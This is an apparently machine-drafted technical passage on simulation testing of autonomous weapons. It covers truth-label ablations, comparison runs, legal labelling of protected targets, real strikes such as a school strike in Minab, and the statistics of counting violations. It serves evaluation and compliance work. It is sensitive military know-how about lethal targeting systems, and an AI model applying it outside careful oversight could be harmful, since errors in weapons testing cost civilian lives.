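| Evidence available to the system | Clear camera view of raised hands from second 5 | Muzzle flashes from 14:00; message about the expired warning at 14:42 |
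| Earliest time the system could know | Second 7 | 14:42 |
| Basis for the status | Scripted event, two lawyers agree | Scripted event, two lawyers agree |

The two times matter most when they differ. A drone that strikes the hospital at 14:41 hits a building that has already lost its protection, but the drone has no information that the warning has expired. A scheme with a single status field would record this strike as lawful. A strike after 14:42 may still be unlawful, because the patients inside count in the proportionality judgement.

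### Correct labels that leave something out

An incomplete world model, unlike an incorrect one, can contain only true information, as with the drone that had no category for medical transport. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that brakes using only feedback from its wheels. On ice, it might stop much better if it also had the temperature, the recent weather or a record of road surfaces. More accurate wheel data would not replace that information.

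Surrender can be missing from a weapon's world model in the same way. A policy might receive only each object's class, position, heading and speed. It would then receive identical inputs for an enemy fighter standing still in a field and for one standing on the same spot with his hands raised, so it would be equally likely to fire in both cases. No change to its training reward could make it spare the surrendering fighter while attacking the other one.

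If the drone fires in both runs, testers may attribute the violation to the policy, even though its inputs could not represent the surrender. One could reasonably blame the designers for letting the drone attack people at all without that information, but the repair differs from that for a policy that fires despite receiving a surrender label. The developers need to add such a label and perhaps a new sensor, or they can restrict the weapon to targets that cannot surrender, such as unoccupied equipment.

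The classifier may have the same gap. Sparrow and colleagues point out that a system trained on labelled examples cannot learn to produce an output that nobody labelled. If the training images were tagged only "person" or "vehicle", the classifier cannot report a surrender.

A world model can also hold the right kind of information at the wrong level of detail. In Sparrow and colleagues' example, knowing that it rained within the past week is less useful than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour. A weapon that updates each person's status every ten seconds could likewise miss a surrender that begins three seconds before impact.

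Testers can find many of these gaps before any run by naming the input that carries each term of the violation condition. In the example, the class carries "person" but no input carries "surrendered", so testers should report any strike on a surrendering fighter as a case of missing information. They can check this diagnosis by adding the missing label in a further experiment, provided the policy can use it. If developers have to retrain the policy first, the experiment compares two different policies and is no longer a simple ablation.

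### A wrong record in Minab

A label can also be wrong before any sensor sees the target. On the same day as the Lamerd strike, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 156 civilians. US military investigators preliminarily attributed the strike to a targeting mistake, according to The News' *UN demands justice after Iran school strike*.

Press reports based on US officials attribute the mistake largely to stored intelligence. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US coverage, gives the most detail. Years earlier, the US military had identified the site as a military facility. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not linked to the main military intelligence database.

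The officials also blamed over-reliance on the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform made by Palantir. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir disputes that its software was at fault, and a spokesperson told reporters that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, and humans decided to strike. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Former officials said AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

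In July 2026, US lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into a strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had still not ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind such a strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026.

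The UN mission published its own findings in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, Reuters). The mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for a neighbouring military site had hit the school by accident, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com. Its report also cites civil society organisations that considered failures of target verification, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation. The United States did not reply to the mission's requests for information.

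If these accounts are right, the building's record was wrong before anyone targeted it. A team that takes truth labels from an outdated target list would reproduce the error. Suppose it builds a simulated town from a real database that lists a school as a barracks. In the truth-label run, the policy receives "barracks" and fires. If the violation check uses the same list, it records no violation. If the check uses a corrected list, it records a persisting violation, which the team would wrongly attribute to the policy instead of the false label.

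The team should therefore take truth labels from the scene as the simulator built it, and check anything imported from the real world against a recent, independent source. It should keep the target list as a separate input, because a fielded weapon would receive one with its orders. A policy may then get "barracks" from the list and "school" from the truth labels for the same building. If it fires, it has relied on an old record despite having a correct current label, and that fault belongs to the policy.

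### When the lawyers disagree

Legal experts can disagree about an event even after a detailed inquiry. The UN mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly in Minab and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, disputes the mission's legal reasoning, and Rona argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. A war-crime finding requires a judgement about the attacker's state of mind. Testers can avoid that part of the dispute by asking lawyers only whether the building was protected when it was struck.

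Some disagreements about status will remain. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, treats a civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position at the front as almost certainly taking a direct part. It considers driving ammunition from a factory to a port too remote to count. Lawyers may reasonably differ over cases between these two. States also differ over objects. The United States accepts that industries sustaining an enemy's war effort, such as oil production, can be military objectives, but the Red Cross does not.

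The presumption of civilian status helps when the facts about a person are unclear, but it helps less when lawyers agree on the facts and interpret the law differently. At least two lawyers should therefore label each scenario independently before the runs, so that the drone's actions can't influence their labels. The team should keep each lawyer's answer and reasons, because a forced consensus would make a contested label look certain.

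Contested cases should be reported separately. Suppose a drone fires in 6 of 100 scenarios where the lawyers agreed that the target was protected, and in 9 of 20 where they split. Reporting 15 violations would include 9 that the lawyers did not agree on. Leaving out the 20 contested scenarios would hide that the drone fires far more often where the law is unsettled. If the policy accepts status labels, testers can also run each contested scenario twice, once with the target labelled protected and once with it labelled a lawful target. If the drone fires both times, the protected label did not stop it from firing, whichever lawyers are right about the target.

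## Replacing the classifier and setting up the comparison runs

After defining violations and labelling every object, the test team must decide where in the weapon's software to insert the truth labels. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes a target-detection system for drone video that illustrates the options. A detector draws a box around each object in the frame and classifies it. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, assigns each object an identity number and logs its path. A third stage plots the objects' positions on an overhead map. Testers could replace only the classes, the boxes and classes together, or the finished tracks. They could also skip all three stages and send the policy the simulator's own record of the scene.

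### Four cut points

| Cut point | What the simulator supplies | Errors that remain | Extra knowledge for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class label only | The true class of each object that the detector found | Missed objects, false detections, wrong positions, tracking errors, delay | Only the correct class |
| Label and detection | A true class and box for each object in view | Tracking and mapping errors, delay | Objects that the detector missed |
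| Label with track | The same, plus identity, heading and speed | Mapping errors, delay | Which object is which after a gap in view |
| Full true state | Everything the simulator stores | None | Hidden objects, exact positions, instant updates |

Replacing only each detection's class with the true one rules out misclassification. The substitution code must first match each detection to a simulated object, usually by checking how much their boxes overlap. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026), which compared a driving planner's decisions under a low-compute detector and a full one, paired boxes only if they overlapped enough and had compatible classes. A weapons test should drop the class condition, because otherwise the code would not pair an ambulance with a detection mislabelled "truck" and could not correct the label.

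A false detection has no true class, so the code should leave the system's own label on it and flag any run in which the drone fires at it. Deleting false detections would change more than the label, and the effect can be large. In the driving study, differences in perception changed the planner's safety score at 45 of 1,440 recorded moments, but at only 6 when the researchers removed the detections that matched no recorded object.

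Supplying true detections as well as true classes ensures that no object is missed, which matters for rules about bystanders. A drone that must hold fire when a civilian is within 50 metres cannot follow that rule if its detector misses the civilian. Supplying only the true class would not help, because there would be no detection to label.

True tracks also prevent identity swaps. When an ambulance and a military truck pass each other, a tracker may swap their identity numbers, and a missile already in flight may then follow the ambulance. However, the simulator keeps each vehicle's identity even while both are behind a building, so the policy would receive the correct identity of whichever comes out first. Testers can avoid this by ending a track whenever the weapon's own tracker would have lost the object.

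Giving the policy the full true state rules out every perception error, so a violation that persists is strong evidence against the policy. Testers can conclude much less if the violation disappears, because the policy also received information that no sensor could have supplied.

### Changing as little as possible

Starting with the class label is safest. If the violation persists, the team can move to the next cut point and run the scenario again. A strike that persists with true classes but disappears with true detections suggests that the detector missed or misplaced an object.

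An experiment with simulated cars shows how much a replacement for the classifier could hide if it supplies too much information. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a street in front of traffic that had right of way. They built the car's perception from the simulator's true positions, but removed whatever was out of view and added sensor error. They state that this baseline "does not represent perfect perception". In about half the runs, they distorted the information further. Missing a vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, a blind region by 4.9, a rotated view by 2.5, a phantom vehicle by 2.2 and a delay by 1.8.

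None of these distortions changed the class of a real vehicle. A weapons team that supplied the full true state would correct all these errors along with the labels, and might then blame the classifier for failures that had other causes, such as delay. The longer of the experiment's two delays was 0.58 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels almost 9 metres. A drone that aims at a truck's old position may lock on to the ambulance following it. If the truth-label run also removes the delay, the strike on the ambulance disappears, even though both vehicles were labelled correctly all along.

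The substitution code should copy the system's own position, time stamp and record of what is visible, and overwrite only the class. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a precedent in which a fast imitation replaces a slow laser-scanner detector. The imitation's output has the same format as the detector's, so the planner can use either one without modification.

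Replacing only the classifier's labels with true ones can also improve the tracking. If the tracker restarts whenever a label changes, as it did in Uber's test car, constant true labels prevent those restarts. Inserting the labels after the tracker avoids this side effect, if the design allows it.

These steps require access to the software. Seif and colleagues distinguish white-box testing, in which testers have full knowledge of a system's internals, from black-box testing, in which they see only inputs and outputs. They note that US defence programmes separate the companies that develop AI systems from the government organisations that test them, and that developers' data is often proprietary. A government tester with black-box access cannot insert a label between the classifier and the policy, so the contract for the weapon has to require an interface there.

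### The confidence problem

A policy may require a minimum confidence score before it fires. A truth label is certain, so the obvious score to give it is 100%. Suppose the drone's classifier labels an ambulance "military truck" with 60% confidence, and the policy fires at anything that scores above 55% as a military truck. In the truth-label run, the policy receives "ambulance, 100%" and holds fire. The violation disappears, so the team blames the classifier, even though the policy fired on an identification with only 60% confidence. The truth-label run cannot show this fault because the policy never receives a low-confidence identification.

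Keeping the old score does not help, because the classifier was 60% confident that the vehicle was a truck and never produced the output "ambulance, 60%".

The remedy is a further run with uncertain but calibrated labels. Labels are calibrated when their scores match how often they are correct, so 60% of the labels scored at 60% are right. Testers can build 100 encounters in which the policy receives "military truck, 60%", and put a truck in 60 of them and an ambulance in the other 40. A policy that fires every time attacks 40 ambulances, and the fault lies in the policy because the scores were accurate. If every score were 95%, the same policy would attack 5 ambulances, and the team would have to judge that number against the threshold it published for the doubt rule.

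To make the uncertain labels realistic, the team can run the real classifier on labelled images from the conditions under test and record how often it gives each label and score for each true class, distance and light level. The substitution code then draws labels and scores from that record. The object's position in the image may also matter. In Seif and colleagues' example, most of the wrong or missing detections were near the edges of the frame.

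The errors also need a realistic duration. If the code draws a new label for every video frame, a drone that waits for ten matching frames will rarely fire on a mistake. But a real classifier might mislabel an ambulance for several seconds because it sees the vehicle from an unusual angle. Nascimento and colleagues allow for both patterns by drawing an error either at every step or once for the whole run. The driving benchmark *Shift & Drift* (2026) gives a reason to test both. Two learned planners lost about 10 points more when errors built up over time than when each error was independent, although the benchmark added noise to the cars' movement, not their perception.

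Graded runs test the drone at levels between its own perception and perfect perception. Testers correct a quarter of the wrong labels, then half, then three quarters, and count the violations each time. They can correct an object's label for its whole time in view to estimate what a better classifier would achieve, or correct scattered single frames to find how few wrong frames are enough to trigger an attack. If violations barely fall until almost every frame is right, the policy may be firing after a single mislabeled frame.

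Graded runs can also distinguish policies that look alike under ideal conditions. In *Shift & Drift*, most planners appeared equally capable until the benchmark added noise.

### The set of comparison runs

A full test of one scenario uses six kinds of run:

| Run | Labels that reach the policy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Own-perception | The classifier's labels | Find the violations that need an explanation |
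| Repeat | The classifier's labels again | Measure how often outcomes change by chance |
| Pass-through | The classifier's labels, sent through the substitution code | Check that the code itself changes nothing |
| Truth-label | True classes | See which violations persist |
| Uncertain-label | Calibrated labels with realistic scores | See whether the policy fires on weak evidence |
| Swapped-label | Deliberately wrong classes | Check that the policy reads the labels |

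All six should use the same scenario and the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's sequence of random values. But the same seed does not guarantee the same chance events, as Buffalo, Pearson and Klein explain for epidemic simulations in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026). In most simulators, each chance event takes the next number in the sequence. If the drone fires in the own-perception run, the simulator may draw 50 numbers to scatter the debris. If it holds fire in the truth-label run, those 50 numbers go to other events, such as whether a pedestrian turns left. From then on, people unconnected to the strike behave differently in the two runs. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that this shift in the sequence makes the outcomes of paired runs quickly lose their correlation after the first difference.

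Buffalo and colleagues solve the problem by computing each random number from the seed and the identity of the event:

```
random number for event e = g(seed, identity of e)
```

If the identity is "pedestrian 12, second junction", that pedestrian gets the same number at that junction in every run, whatever the drone has done. *AETHER* more simply gives each simulated pedestrian or cyclist a separate random sequence, so one person's choices don't affect another's. An extra decision by one pedestrian can still change that pedestrian's later decisions.

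#### Repeat and pass-through runs

Identical runs may end differently even with aligned random numbers. When *AETHER* repeated its episodes unchanged, a collision appeared or disappeared in roughly 5 to 10% of them. The problem can be larger in other simulators. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites research by Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that a third of driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that the result could change between identical runs. They traced this to unintended randomness in the simulator, with sources including bugs and the rendering engine. The weapon's own software can also behave differently from run to run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a robot whose generative policy may produce different actions from the same instruction and starting position.

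If 5% of outcomes change by chance between identical runs, a team that tests 200 scenarios should expect about 10 changes. A difference of 12 outcomes between the own-perception and truth-label runs would be weak evidence that the labels mattered. The team should repeat the truth-label run too, since chance may change more or fewer of its outcomes.

The pass-through run tests the substitution code by having it receive the classifier's labels and send them on unchanged. The results should differ from the own-perception run no more than the repeat does. A larger difference means that the code has altered something else, for example by delaying each label by one frame or dropping the confidence score. Buffalo and colleagues describe a similar check with a simulated placebo vaccine, which has no effect on anyone but makes the program draw extra random numbers. If infections change, the random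 numbers are no longer aligned. They caution that matching results do not prove that everything is aligned. The same applies to a pass-through run, because code that handles the classifier's labels correctly may still attach truth labels to the wrong objects.

Each run also needs a fresh copy of the policy. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* used a new planner for each source of perception because the planner carried internal information from one moment to the next. A drone that starts its truth-label run with information from the own-perception run might still treat the ambulance as a truck.

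#### The swapped-label run

If the drone commits the same violations with truth labels as with its own, the policy may be taking in the label "ambulance" and firing anyway, or the label may never reach the decision to fire. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) shows why the unchanged result alone cannot settle which. It tested a rule-based driving planner, PDM-Closed, with different forecasts of where other vehicles would go. The planner scored 41.07 without forecasts, 92.84 when it assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant velocity, and 93.80 with perfect forecasts. The planner therefore relied on forecasts, even though making them perfect barely changed its score.

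Testers can swap the labels to find out whether the policy uses them. They label the ambulance "military truck" and the truck "ambulance". A policy that relies on the labels and spares ambulances should attack the real ambulance and spare the truck. Testers do not count strikes in this run as violations, because they are not evidence of whether the policy follows the rules.

The drone may attack both vehicles again, either because the policy ignores the labels or because it treats both trucks and ambulances as targets. To distinguish these cases, the team can give the truck a label that the drone reliably spares in other scenarios, such as "friendly vehicle". If the drone still fires, the label probably isn't affecting the decision, and the truth-label run is invalid until the team finds out why.

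### Closed loop and replay

In a replay, testers feed a fixed recording to the weapon's software and log its decisions. The scene stays the same whichever labels the policy receives, so testers can find the first moment when a different label led to a different decision. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* used this method at its 1,440 recorded moments. Because the recording is fixed, a replay cannot show what would have happened after a different decision.

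In closed loop, the two runs diverge after the first changed decision. Suppose the drone in the own-perception run fires at an ambulance at second 20 and flies home. With truth labels, it does not fire at the ambulance, continues along the road and fires at a school bus at second 50. Each run contains one violation, so a team that compared only the totals would conclude that the labels made no difference, even though the violations are different events.

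Testers should therefore log the first decision that differs between the two runs in each pair. Until that decision, everything outside the drone's software should be identical, and any difference is a fault in the setup. The truth-label run may then reach situations that the own-perception run never did. To study the strike on the ambulance separately, the team can save the simulation shortly before second 20 and continue it twice, once with each set of labels. The saved copy must include the policy's memory, which may already contain the wrong label. If it does, the team needs a run with truth labels from the first detection to see what the policy would have done without the mistake.

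Scripted events can go wrong when paths differ between runs. *AETHER* tested a scripted pedestrian who started walking when the car's time to collision fell below 4 seconds, but the script also sent the pedestrian into the road when the car was on a parallel street. In a weapons test, a surrender scripted to begin when the drone comes within 500 metres will start at different times if the drone takes different routes. A surrender scripted for a fixed time will start at the same time in every run, but the drone may have left by then.

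The quality of the simulated images affects the two main runs unequally. *RECAST* (2026) kept the same driving planner and changed only how the simulator drew the other vehicles, and the results of the drives changed. In a weapons test, the classifier could misidentify a badly drawn ambulance in the own-perception run, but the truth labels would still be correct. Any resulting violation would disappear under truth labels, and the team would report a recognition problem that might not exist with real cameras. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on simulated and real images from similar distances would reveal this error.

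### Scenarios that set the mission against the rule

If a drone can complete its mission without approaching a protected target, the test reveals little about whether it would obey the rule when doing so conflicts with the mission. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes hard ethical decisions as those in which mission objectives conflict with what is right. One of its examples is whether to stop a weapon from firing at a high-value target beside an area full of civilians.

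The rule and the mission conflict most sharply when a protected object blocks the only route to the target. Suppose the drone has orders to destroy a missile launcher inside a tunnel, and an ambulance is parked across the only entrance. The drone can reach the launcher only by destroying the ambulance, so the correct outcome is a failed mission. The team can weaken the incentive to strike the ambulance by adding a second entrance that takes ten minutes longer to reach, or by lowering the value assigned to destroying the launcher. If the drone strikes the ambulance more often when that value is higher, the policy is probably weighing the rule against the mission's value.

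*AETHER* first ran each planner through scenes with no one crossing and kept only the scenes that the planner completed safely. It then placed a pedestrian or cyclist on the route the planner had chosen. A weapons team could likewise run the mission without protected objects, record the drone's route and lines of fire, and put the ambulance there. If the drone then strikes the ambulance, a general inability to fly the mission is unlikely to be the cause. The method discards many scenes. One of the four planners had only two usable scenes for pedestrians and one for cyclists.

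The team also needs to show that a drone could have obeyed the rule. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a study of driving models on real vehicles, checked its simulator in a similar way. Recorded human driving completed all 90 test events, so the simulation was not causing the planners' failures. For the tunnel, a simple scripted drone that reaches the entrance, holds fire and returns home would show that the violation was avoidable.

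Every set of scenarios should also include lawful targets, because otherwise a drone that never fires would pass. In a matching version of the tunnel scenario, an empty military truck blocks the entrance in place of the ambulance. A drone that destroys the truck and spares the ambulance is distinguishing between them. If it spares both, the absence of violations may mean only that it failed to find a target or that its weapon was disabled in the simulation. The lawful version should have the same light, distance and mission value, so that the drone has no other reason to behave differently.

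### A proposal to test a weapon's digital twin

Akay and colleagues' paper is a rare published proposal for simulated testing that treats a weapon's classifier accuracy and its rules of engagement as explicit settings. It concerns "simulated command", in which a computer explores many possible courses of action. A human commander would approve ethical measures beforehand and choose from the best options afterwards, but no human would judge each decision inside the simulation.

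In the paper's example, enemy armoured vehicles approach a friendly patrol that has an autonomous weapon. The rules of engagement allow the weapon to act only if it can distinguish targets from non-targets with high confidence. A digital twin (a software copy of the weapon) would decide whether to strike in each of many generated situations. The testing software would score every decision on proportionality and on force protection, which stands for the military advantage of attacking.

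The paper fixes the classifier's performance in advance. Of the objects the classifier labels as targets, 85% are targets (precision), and it finds 75% of the real targets (recall). For non-targets, precision is 95% and recall is 92%. The mission requires an overall accuracy of at least 88%.

A perfect-perception ablation could use the same arrangement, with precision and recall set to perfect for a truth-label run and to values in between for graded runs. Akay and colleagues do not vary their figures, which also show that accuracy settings chosen this way can contradict each other. If the classifier sorts one set of objects into targets and non-targets, the two recall figures and a target precision of 85% are possible only if about 38% of the objects are targets. Non-target precision would then be about 86%, not 95%, and overall accuracy would also be about 86%, too low for the mission.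 The figures could all be right only if they came from different sets of objects. A test team can avoid such contradictions by specifying how often the classifier gives each label to each true class and calculating the summary figures from that.

Akay and colleagues drew 1,200 samples from a distribution instead of running a digital twin, and used them to compare ways of combining the two ethical scores. One kind of scenario averaged 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the other averaged 8 and 10. A method based only on how much the scores varied weighted force protection at 54% and proportionality at 46%, and ranked the first kind higher, by 9.94 to 8.92. Another method gave more weight to a measure if its variation differed from what a human expert expected. Its weights were 7% and 93%, and it ranked the second kind higher, by 9.86 to 4.77.

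A combined score like this is unsuitable for counting violations because a high score for force protection can offset a low one for proportionality, whereas no military advantage makes it lawful to attack a fighter who has surrendered. In the example, sensors and intelligence have also found no civilians in the area. To turn the example into a test for violations, a team would have to add protected targets and record each attack on them separately.

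### Checklist of invalid set-ups

The symptoms below usually appear in the logs before anyone counts violations. Each is a reason to fix the set-up and rerun the scenario.

| Invalid set-up | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Labels do not reach the decision to fire | The drone fires at an object even when it carries a label that the drone otherwise spares |
| The substitution code changes more than the label | Pass-through results differ from the own-perception run more often than repeats do |
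| The code pairs labels with the wrong objects | A label jumps from one vehicle to another as they pass |
| The policy receives hidden objects | The drone turns away from an ambulance before its sensors have a clear view |
| The substitution removes delay | Labels reach the policy earlier in the truth-label run than in the pass-through run |
| Every label is certain | All confidence scores in the log are 100%, and no uncertain-label run exists |
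| Simulated errors are too brief | Labels flicker from frame to frame, unlike those of the real classifier |
| Chance events share one random sequence | Distant civilians change their behaviour after the drone holds fire |
| The policy keeps its memory between runs | Results depend on the order of the runs |
| Simulated images are poor | The classifier makes far more mistakes in the simulator than on comparable real images |
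| A scripted event depends on the drone's position | The same fighter surrenders at different times in the two runs |
| No scenario contains a lawful target | The drone commits no violations and never fires |
| The scenario allows no lawful response | Even a scripted drone with orders to hold fire records a violation |

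## Counting violations and assigning them to perception or policy

Each scenario has two main outcomes, one from the own-perception run and one from the truth-label run. In the invented example used throughout this section, a team runs 400 scenarios, each with one protected target. If the drone commits a violation in both runs of a scenario, both therefore involve the same target. The drone commits violations in 48 scenarios with its own perception and in 10 with truth labels.

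| Invented example | Violation with truth labels | No violation with truth labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation with own perception | 6 | 42 | 48 |
| No violation with own perception | 4 | 348 | 352 |
| Total | 10 | 390 | 400 |

The persisting share is the fraction of own-perception violations that occur again with truth labels. Here it is 6/48, or 12.5%. Dividing the totals (10/48) gives 20.8%, which is wrong because 4 of the 10 truth-label violations are new. If all 10 were new, this calculation would still give 20.8%, even though truth labels had prevented every original violation. The team should therefore publish all four counts. It should also say that the share is imprecise, because with only 48 own-perception violations, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 25%.

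### Testing whether the labels made a difference

Some outcomes change between runs by chance. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 46 scenarios whose outcome changed. If the labels made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 42 to 4:

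```
p = 2 × [C(46,0) + C(46,1) + C(46,2) + C(46,3) + C(46,4)] / 2^46
  = 2 × 179,447 / 70,368,744,177,664
  ≈ 0.000000005
```

C(46,k) is the number of ways to choose k scenarios out of 46, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. The probability is about 5 in a billion, so chance is not a credible explanation.

The choice of test matters more when few outcomes change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact test is too cautious. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In one of their medical examples, 7 patients changed in one direction and 1 in the other. The exact test gave a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gave 0.039, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. Across 9,595 combinations of settings, the mid-p test's false-alarm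 rate never exceeded the intended 5%. Because the two versions can disagree, a team should choose one before it sees the results.

A small p-value does not measure the size of the effect. In the invented example, truth labels lower the violation rate by 9.5 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 6 to 13 points.

To assess the 4 new violations, the team can repeat the own-perception runs unchanged. Suppose the repeat produces violations in 5 scenarios that had none the first time. The truth-label runs had only 4, so there is no sign that truth labels cause new violations, though they might in a jointly trained system. Truth labels could still have caused one of the 4. To check, the team can run that scenario 20 more times with each set of labels, using different random seeds. If the violation occurs in 18 of the truth-label runs and 1 of the own-perception runs, the difference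 is not due to chance.

Chance also removes violations. If 5 new ones appear in a repeat, about 5 should also disappear, so a few of the 42 disappearances were probably not caused by the labels, which would make the persisting share slightly too low. The net reduction of 38 violations is more reliable because chance changes in opposite directions tend to cancel.

### What the violation rate covers

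The violation rate with truth labels is 10/400, or 2.5%, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 4.6%. The lower limit is the rate at which 2.5% of such tests would produce 10 or more violations, and the upper limit is the rate at which 2.5% would produce 10 or fewer.

The interval allows for luck in which scenarios the team happened to draw. It does not allow for a biased selection. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) bases its estimates of failure rates on test cases chosen at random from the conditions in which a system will operate, and notes that existing test cases often have a different distribution. Suppose half of the 400 scenarios take place at dusk, with 8 violations, and half in daylight, with 2. If only a tenth of real missions take place at dusk, the expected rate is not 2.5% but 1.3%:

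```
0.1 × 8/200 + 0.9 × 2/200 = 0.013
```

Reweighting works only if the team knows how common each condition is. Nobody knows how often an ambulance will block the only entrance to a tunnel that hides a missile launcher. The team can use the violation rate from scenarios built around such conflicts to compare two versions of a drone, but not to predict how often either will commit violations in use.

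### What zero violations would show

If the truth-label runs had produced no violations, the true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate r at which 400 clean runs would occur only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − r)^400 = 0.05,  so  r ≈ 0.75%
```

Dividing 3 by the number of runs, known as the "rule of three", gives almost the same answer. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 runs without a violation. If one violation occurs, it needs about 4,740 runs in total.

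*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies from their behaviour alone, applies the same calculation to a simulated robot. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence, and the number of episodes needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the bound. *CORE-RL* suggests adding runs only while certification remains feasible. A weapons team that adds runs this way should fix its stopping rule in advance, because stopping as soon as the bound looks acceptable makes a false pass more likely.

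A clean result is good evidence against common violations but almost no evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the probability of a clean result under two possible violation rates. In the 400 runs, a clean result is 7.5 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.2 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%.

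These calculations assume that the runs are independent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems in closed loop, shows how much the bound depends on the unit counted. It recorded no false detections in 20 physical components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-detection rate. Dividing the same data into 54 units lowers the bound to 5.4%. If the 400 drone scenarios are 20 scenes with 20 slight variations each, and the variations of a scene nearly always have the same outcome, the appropriate bound is closer to 14% than to 0.75%.

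A count of zero violations also depends on how thoroughly the team looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for medical researchers, advises checking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harm. A violation checker that records missile releases but not missed chances to abort could report zero violations for a drone that lets its missiles hit surrendering fighters.

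The same arithmetic applies to road testing. Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need millions, if not billions, of test miles to demonstrate how reliably they avoid injuries and deaths. Simulation makes 2,995 runs practical, but the team still has to write enough different scenarios.

### Setting the label instead of observing it

The truth-label run is an experiment because the testers impose the correct label. In causal notation, the violation rate it measures is P(violation | do(label = truth)), where "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets. This differs from P(violation | label = truth), the rate in scenarios where the classifier happened to be right.

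Suppose the classifier labelled everything correctly in 300 of the 400 own-perception runs, and the drone committed 3 violations in those runs, a rate of 1%. The rate is 2.5% in the truth-label runs, which also include the dusty and crowded scenarios. A classifier is most often right in clear conditions on open roads, where a policy also has more time to hold fire. A team with only ordinary logs would see the 1% and underestimate how often the policy breaks the rule.

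### Adding a reference policy

Truth labels show how the drone behaves with perfect perception. To learn what a repaired policy would achieve, the team can add a reference policy that never engages an object labelled protected. The simplest version forwards the drone's own commands but blocks any attack on such an object and diverts a missile already in flight if there is time. It can still attack lawful targets, unlike a drone that always holds fire.

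Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, built ideal substitutes for the perception, prediction, localisation and control components of Apollo, an open-source driving system. They could not build one for the planner because they knew of no planning algorithm guaranteed to find the best path in the time available. A reference policy that enforces a single prohibition is much easier to build, but it is ideal only with respect to that prohibition and may fail the mission.

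Running every combination of labels and policy gives four violation rates:

| Invented example | Own policy | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Own perception | 12% | 9% |
| Truth labels | 2.5% | 0% |

When the reference policy relies on the drone's own perception, it still commits violations in 9% of scenarios, because it cannot spare an ambulance that the classifier has labelled a truck.

How much of the 12% comes from perception depends on which part the team replaces first:

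| Order of replacement | Drop from replacing perception | Drop from replacing the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Perception first | 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 points | 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 points |
| Policy first | 9 − 0 = 9 points | 12 − 9 = 3 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9.25 points | 2.75 points |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) describes the conditions that only this method satisfies, including that the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and a part that never affects the result gets nothing. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses the same method to explain errors in forecasts of loan losses, replacing the actual default, loss and prepayment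 figures with model estimates one at a time. Each additional part doubles the number of combinations, so treating the tracker as a separate part would require eight sets of runs instead of four.

The average is a fair way to divide the total, but it does not predict the effect of a repair. If the team plans to fix only the classifier, the relevant figure is the 9.5-point drop, which assumes the new classifier is perfect.

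### When both parts contribute

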